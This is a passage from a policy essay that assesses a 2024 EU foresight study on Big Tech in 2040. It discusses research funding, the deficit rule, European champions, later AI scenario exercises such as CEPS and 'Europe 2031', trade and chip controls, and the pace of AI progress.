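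Company budgets show how expensive it is to compete in a field, but not how much the public should spend there. If companies are already spending heavily on AI assistants, a euro of public money may do more good in research on a neglected disease. But companies may have too little reason to pay for research on the safety of those assistants, so public money would be well spent on it, even though it is close to work that companies fund. A research ministry would therefore have to compare budgets field by field, and would sometimes decide to reduce its own spending in fields where companies spend more.

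#### Big bets and small bets

Mendonça and his co-authors also recommended a mix of "big bets" and "small bets". Big bets put a lot of money behind one aim, while small bets support many experiments in the hope that a few produce something nobody planned.

A funder might want both large and small projects. Suppose €1bn could pay for either one project with a 10% chance of a breakthrough or 100 independent projects of €10m, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one breakthrough among the small projects is about 63%. The small projects look much better, but only if the breakthroughs are equally valuable, and some aims can't be divided up, such as building a particle accelerator or training a leading AI model.

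The Commission's proposal for 2028–2034 contains both kinds. It lists "moonshots" in areas such as fusion energy and quantum computing, and it continues the European Research Council, which pays scientists to pursue their own ideas. A separate European Competitiveness Fund would support companies from research through to production. In February 2025, the Commission had also announced a €20bn fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. These centres may be less risky than backing a single company, because many other developers could use them if the first users failed.

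#### The deficit rule

The boldest financial proposal is to exempt education and research spending from the EU's deficit rule, which says a government's yearly borrowing should not exceed 3% of national income. The case for an exemption is that the benefits of research and education come over decades, while a finance minister who has to reduce borrowing this year will look for cuts that voters won't notice before the next election.

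Taken literally, though, the exemption would be very large. EU governments spend nearly 5% of national income on education and about 0.7% on research. If none of that counted, a government could borrow around 8% of national income and still comply, so the rule would hardly restrain anyone. Officials would also have a strong incentive to relabel other spending as education. Exempting only increases above the current level would keep most of the benefit with much less risk.

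The EU reformed its budget rules in April 2024 and kept the 3% limit without such an exemption, but it made two smaller concessions. Governments can spread a budget adjustment over seven years instead of four if they commit to suitable reforms and investments. The yearly spending limits that the Commission now monitors also exclude the national share of spending on programmes that the EU co-finances, which can include research.

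Since 2025 the EU has made a much larger exception for defence, which lets governments exceed their spending limits by up to 1.5% of national income for four years. More than half of the member states have taken it up, so exempting a favoured purpose is politically possible. The defence exception benefits military research but not universities or civilian laboratories.

### Does the general advice hold in every scenario?

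"Develop Europe's own leading actors" is the natural recommendation to test, because the authors presented it as valid in all four scenarios and a good deal of money would depend on it.

The policy suits "Pax technologica" best, because each bloc in that scenario needs its own suppliers. It also suits "Re-matching", which comes about partly because governments back new companies. In both scenarios, the policy needs to be combined with strict competition enforcement, for the reasons shown in the 2022 forerunner scenario.

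"Winners tech all" is a more difficult case. Europe would have the strongest motive to build an alternative there but the least chance of success, because the three conglomerates already control the customers and the computing power. A direct copy of one of them would probably fail, but a company that makes something they cannot do without might succeed. The Dutch firm ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. The advice works in this scenario if "leading" means indispensable in one field, but following it is likely to waste money if "leading" means large in every field.

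The advice fits poorly in "Closet liberalism", where size brings little advantage and governments are too weak to pick companies and support them for twenty years. A European champion founded in 2026 might be an expensive utility by 2040. The advice could be defended by counting a cluster of small firms as a "leading actor", but with a definition that broad, it amounts to little more than wanting European technology to do well, which is compatible with every scenario.

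Another problem with the test is that it treats the four worlds as independent of what Europe does, when the EU is large enough to affect the outcome. If the EU spends heavily on champions and protects them from foreign rivals, other countries may respond in kind, making "Pax technologica" more likely. The policy would then seem right partly because it had helped create the conditions that suit it.

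Some of the less prominent recommendations hold up better across the four scenarios. Small bets on research are useful in all of them and easy to abandon. Capable supervisors matter wherever companies are powerful, so only "Closet liberalism" has a limited need for them. Support for champions can hold up better too if governments start with reversible measures, such as purchase contracts and shared computing centres, and delay permanent ownership stakes and closed markets until they know more about which scenario is unfolding.

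## How the study was used, and how its assumptions have held up

Most known readers of the Big Tech study work in research policy, as DG RTD intended. SwissCore summarised it for them, concentrating on the advice to develop European technology leaders, compare research budgets and combine big bets with experiments. That focus suits readers who follow research funding, but the summary leaves out the study's most contentious proposals, which are to limit purchases of start-ups and to consider breaking up very large firms.

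### A workshop in Vienna

The best-documented use of the study was at a half-day workshop on Austria and the "digital multinationals", held by the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology on 20 June 2024. According to the programme, AIT's *Zukunftsdialog für Österreichs Wirtschaft und Politik* (2024), the innovation researcher Bernhard Dachs had ten minutes to present the European findings. Two panels followed. The first, which included speakers from Microsoft and the consumer-protection side of the Chamber of Labour, discussed what Big Tech would mean for consumers. The second discussed whether Austria could attract Big Tech companies and whether it wanted to.

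The study's broad definition of "Big Tech" doesn't seem to have caught on. AIT used the term for companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, leaving out the drug and aircraft makers that the study includes. In a later *Telecommunications Policy* paper, study coordinator Mendonça and his co-authors (2025) similarly contrast Big Tech with "traditional industrial champions" such as Big Pharma.

In August 2025, AIT Austrian Institute of Technology described a Foresight Brief on the same subject. AIT's researchers thought European technology giants might well settle in Austria if the EU closed itself off, because the country already does more research for its size than most EU members. On balance, they still preferred continued globalisation.

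The AIT researchers also looked for measures that would help in any scenario, but they chose rather different ones from Mendonça's team. They wanted the EU to complete its single market for digital services, unite its capital markets and attract more talent from outside. None of this requires a government to pick a future champion, so a wrong guess about 2040 would do less harm. But uniform European rules would help a foreign platform as much as a European start-up, and perhaps more, because the platform is already able to serve the whole continent. Most of these measures are also beyond Austria's control. For national policy, the researchers made only modest suggestions, such as more digital content in schools and training.

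Elsewhere the study seems to have attracted little notice. Press coverage and published criticism are hard to find, and the clearest academic citation is by Archibugi (2026), who co-wrote the study. *Building the Technological Competences for a European Renaissance* cites it only for the point that Europe lacks top corporations in information and communication technology.

### What two contributors proposed next

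In his paper, Archibugi goes well beyond the study by proposing new companies on the Airbus model. He wants governments to control these companies, which would work in fields including online shopping, search engines, AI, payments and social networks. He suggests spending about €150bn a year, six times the yearly amount the Commission has proposed for the next Framework Programme. A few countries could start without the others, as happened with Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN.

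He prefers companies to grants because, by his account, Europe's public research compares well with that of the United States and China, and the shortfall is in business research. More money for universities will achieve little if no firm turns the results into products. This weakens the study's advice to compare public research budgets with those of the technology giants, because matching those budgets would not by itself produce such firms.

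The argument for public control is about dependence. If a German buys an American car, the US government can't easily stop him from driving it, but it can order an American company to cut off his email. Archibugi thinks American technology firms now serve their government's interests much as Chinese ones do, and that the independent global corporation no longer exists. Using a European supplier would reduce the risk of a cutoff ordered by the US government.

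Airbus is a poor model for some of the fields on his list, though. An airline can buy a few Airbus planes and keep its Boeings, but someone who joins a new social network leaves most of their contacts behind. A new supplier of cloud computing or AI models has an easier task, since customers can switch one job at a time. The proposal would be more convincing if it started with those two fields and postponed or dropped the idea of a European social network.

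Cecilia Rikap, one of the experts Mendonça's team consulted, also favours a leading role for public bodies. But her 2025 roadmap for digital sovereignty defines the goal as democratic control of essential technologies by states and their people. A state-controlled giant might not meet that standard, because it could protect Europeans from decisions made in Washington without giving them any more say over the service than they have now.

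### Two later exercises that put AI first

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, ran a foresight exercise on what AI in Europe might look like in 2045. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day workshop with 21 experts. The exercise used two pairs of axes. The political axes were whether countries coordinate their rules for AI and whether companies or governments direct the research. The technological axes were whether AI's abilities grow exponentially or in ever smaller steps, and whether AI replaces workers or assists them.

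Each pair gives four scenarios, so there are sixteen combinations. The experts voted on which scenarios were most likely to occur together, and the CEPS team picked two combinations for closer study. In one, countries coordinate, companies lead, AI improves quickly and many jobs disappear. In the other, the world is fragmented, governments lead, progress is slower and AI mostly assists people. Aires Gomes and colleagues concluded that Europe's competitiveness would depend more on whether European institutions could govern AI and share out the gains than on how fast the technology advanced.

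Neither future matches 2026 very well. Countries disagree about the rules, as in the second, but companies lead the research and AI is improving quickly, as in the first. The voting favored combinations that seemed to belong together, which may have steered the team away from this mixture.

The credits at the front of the CEPS report don't list a funder. The listed participants have a fair spread of interests. They include two people from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and one from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

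"Europe 2031", published on 11 June 2026, is an 18,000-word story whose main character, a Commission official, can't get her bosses to take AI seriously, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Daan Juijn and seven co-authors wrote it in a personal capacity, mostly in their free time. The Arq Foundation, a think tank where two of them work, paid for things like the website and translation. "Europe 2031" received no money from the AI industry, although some of its authors have invested in European AI companies.

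Computing power is central to the plot. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5% and America's at 80%. In the story, the United States starts to ration the best AI systems by country in 2029, and most of Europe ends up in the second tier. Two years later, the US government moves to seize ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines and Europe's only remaining strong source of leverage.

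| | The 2024 study | CEPS | Europe 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looks ahead to** | 2040 | 2045 | 2031, with an epilogue in 2034 |
| **Main uncertainty** | Open or restricted exchange; large or smaller firms | Rules for AI, who leads research, pace of AI, effect on work | Whether Europe gains enough leverage to secure access to the best AI |
| **Pace of AI** | Not an axis | An axis | Fast in the only storyline |
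| **Computing power** | Not an axis | A question put to participants | The main source of power |

Juijn and his co-authors doubt that Europe can still compete in large language models, the technology behind today's AI assistants. They want it to concentrate on robots and industrial AI instead, and to build data centres with American partners, under European jurisdiction and with guaranteed access to the best models. They also want a coalition with countries such as Japan, Canada and Britain. They would spend heavily to make Europe a partner that American suppliers can't do without, which is close to the opposite of Archibugi's plan to spend heavily on replacing those suppliers.

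The technology-policy researcher Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, objected that the plan asks Europe to give up a lot, including climate goals and labour laws, based on uncertain assumptions. Leaders can wrongly dismiss a frightening scenario that is real or commit to one that isn't, and Kaltheuner thinks the story covers only the first mistake.

Juijn and his co-authors warned that they were not making a prediction. But all five of their recommendations respond to one course of events, and they don't help a reader judge what the data centres would be worth if AI progress slowed. The older study has an advantage here, because in one of its four scenarios, "Closet liberalism", an expensive champion would be of little use. But none of those scenarios requires a reader to plan for AI that improves as fast as Juijn and his co-authors expect.

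### Trade: closed for cars, open for software

International exchange has become more restricted since January 2024. European exporters now face American duties of 15%, which the EU accepted without serious retaliation, as Archibugi recounts. The World Trade Organization can't settle disputes over such duties because the United States has blocked its dispute body since 2019. The EU also postponed a planned tax on digital advertising.

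Europe has been considering barriers of its own. In July 2025, The Irish Times' *Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy?* reported that the EU wanted governments to exclude foreign bidders from public tenders under a planned procurement law. A lobby group whose members include many large technology companies replied that such restrictions distract from the real task of creating a working single market with simple rules.

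Controls on computing are even tighter. American rules already kept the best AI chips out of China. Since November 2026 they also require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

All this points towards the closed end of the study's first axis, but a single axis can't show how uneven the change is. A European car maker pays a duty to sell in America, while American platforms still sell to Europeans fairly freely. The limits on AI come from the seller's side. According to Europe 2031, an American executive order of 2026 sends new frontier models through a classified review and lets Washington choose which partners get them first. Europe could therefore fail to get these models even if it kept its own market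 completely open.

In "Pax technologica", every bloc has its own giants. The study has no scenario for a closed world in which America and China have the giants and Europe has none, although this is the future that worries Archibugi and roughly the one "Europe 2031" describes. Adding it would make the scenarios much more useful to a European government, because the advice to regulate and promote champions at home assumes that Europe already has them.

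### New leaders, old giants

On the second axis, the evidence since 2024 points towards very large firms. Archibugi estimates that digital industries took less than 20 years to reach a level of concentration that car making took more than a century to reach. The five largest spenders on research have pulled further ahead, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, has become the world's most valuable company. Market value mostly reflects investors' expectations, so it is weaker evidence than sales or research budgets, but here it is consistent with both.

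The leaders in AI itself are younger firms. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked a model from Anthropic first and one from OpenAI second. In 2023, when Mendonça and his co-authors were working on the study, neither developer was among the world's largest companies by sales or research spending, so a search for Big Tech by size alone would have missed both.

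The study links the rise of new companies with the decline of the old ones, most clearly in "Re-matching". So far, new companies have risen without the old ones declining. OpenAI grew using Microsoft's data centres and Anthropic using those of Amazon and Google, so the newcomers' success also brought business to the giants. The study's second axis combines who leads a market with how concentrated it is, although these are separate questions. A competition authority that saw new companies at the top of the AI rankings could easily conclude that the market was opening up, even though the same few companies still owned the data centres.

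### The pace of AI

Neither of the study's axes measures how fast AI improves. That was defensible in 2023, but it is now the biggest gap in the scheme. Anthropic's Claude models wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026). The evaluation group METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. The expectation in "Winners tech all" that general AI will arrive in 2050 now looks very late.

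Whether fast AI progress fits anywhere on the scenario grid matters more than that date. Such progress seems to favour the large-firm half, because it has required enormous amounts of computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to challenge this in early 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American systems at low cost. Juijn and his co-authors disagree with the many Europeans who took this as proof that catching up was cheap, because cheaper methods also help those who own the most chips.

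By their own figures, America has 80% of the world's AI computing and Europe has 5%, a lead of 16 to 1. If a new method cut the computing needed for a given result to a tenth, both could do ten times as much. Europe would be much better off, but America's lead would still be 16 to 1.

Whether this matters depends on what the AI is used for. A hospital planning its operations needs only a system that is good enough, and cheaper methods will eventually provide one, whoever leads. That would suit the small firms of "Closet liberalism". But to defend its computers, the hospital needs a system at least as good as its attackers'. In "Europe 2031", organisations that have switched to weaker European AI end up paying the ransoms during a wave of ransomware in 2027. Cheap AI could therefore make the scenarios in the small-firm half of the grid more likely in much of the economy, while security would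 still depend on whoever has the most computing power.
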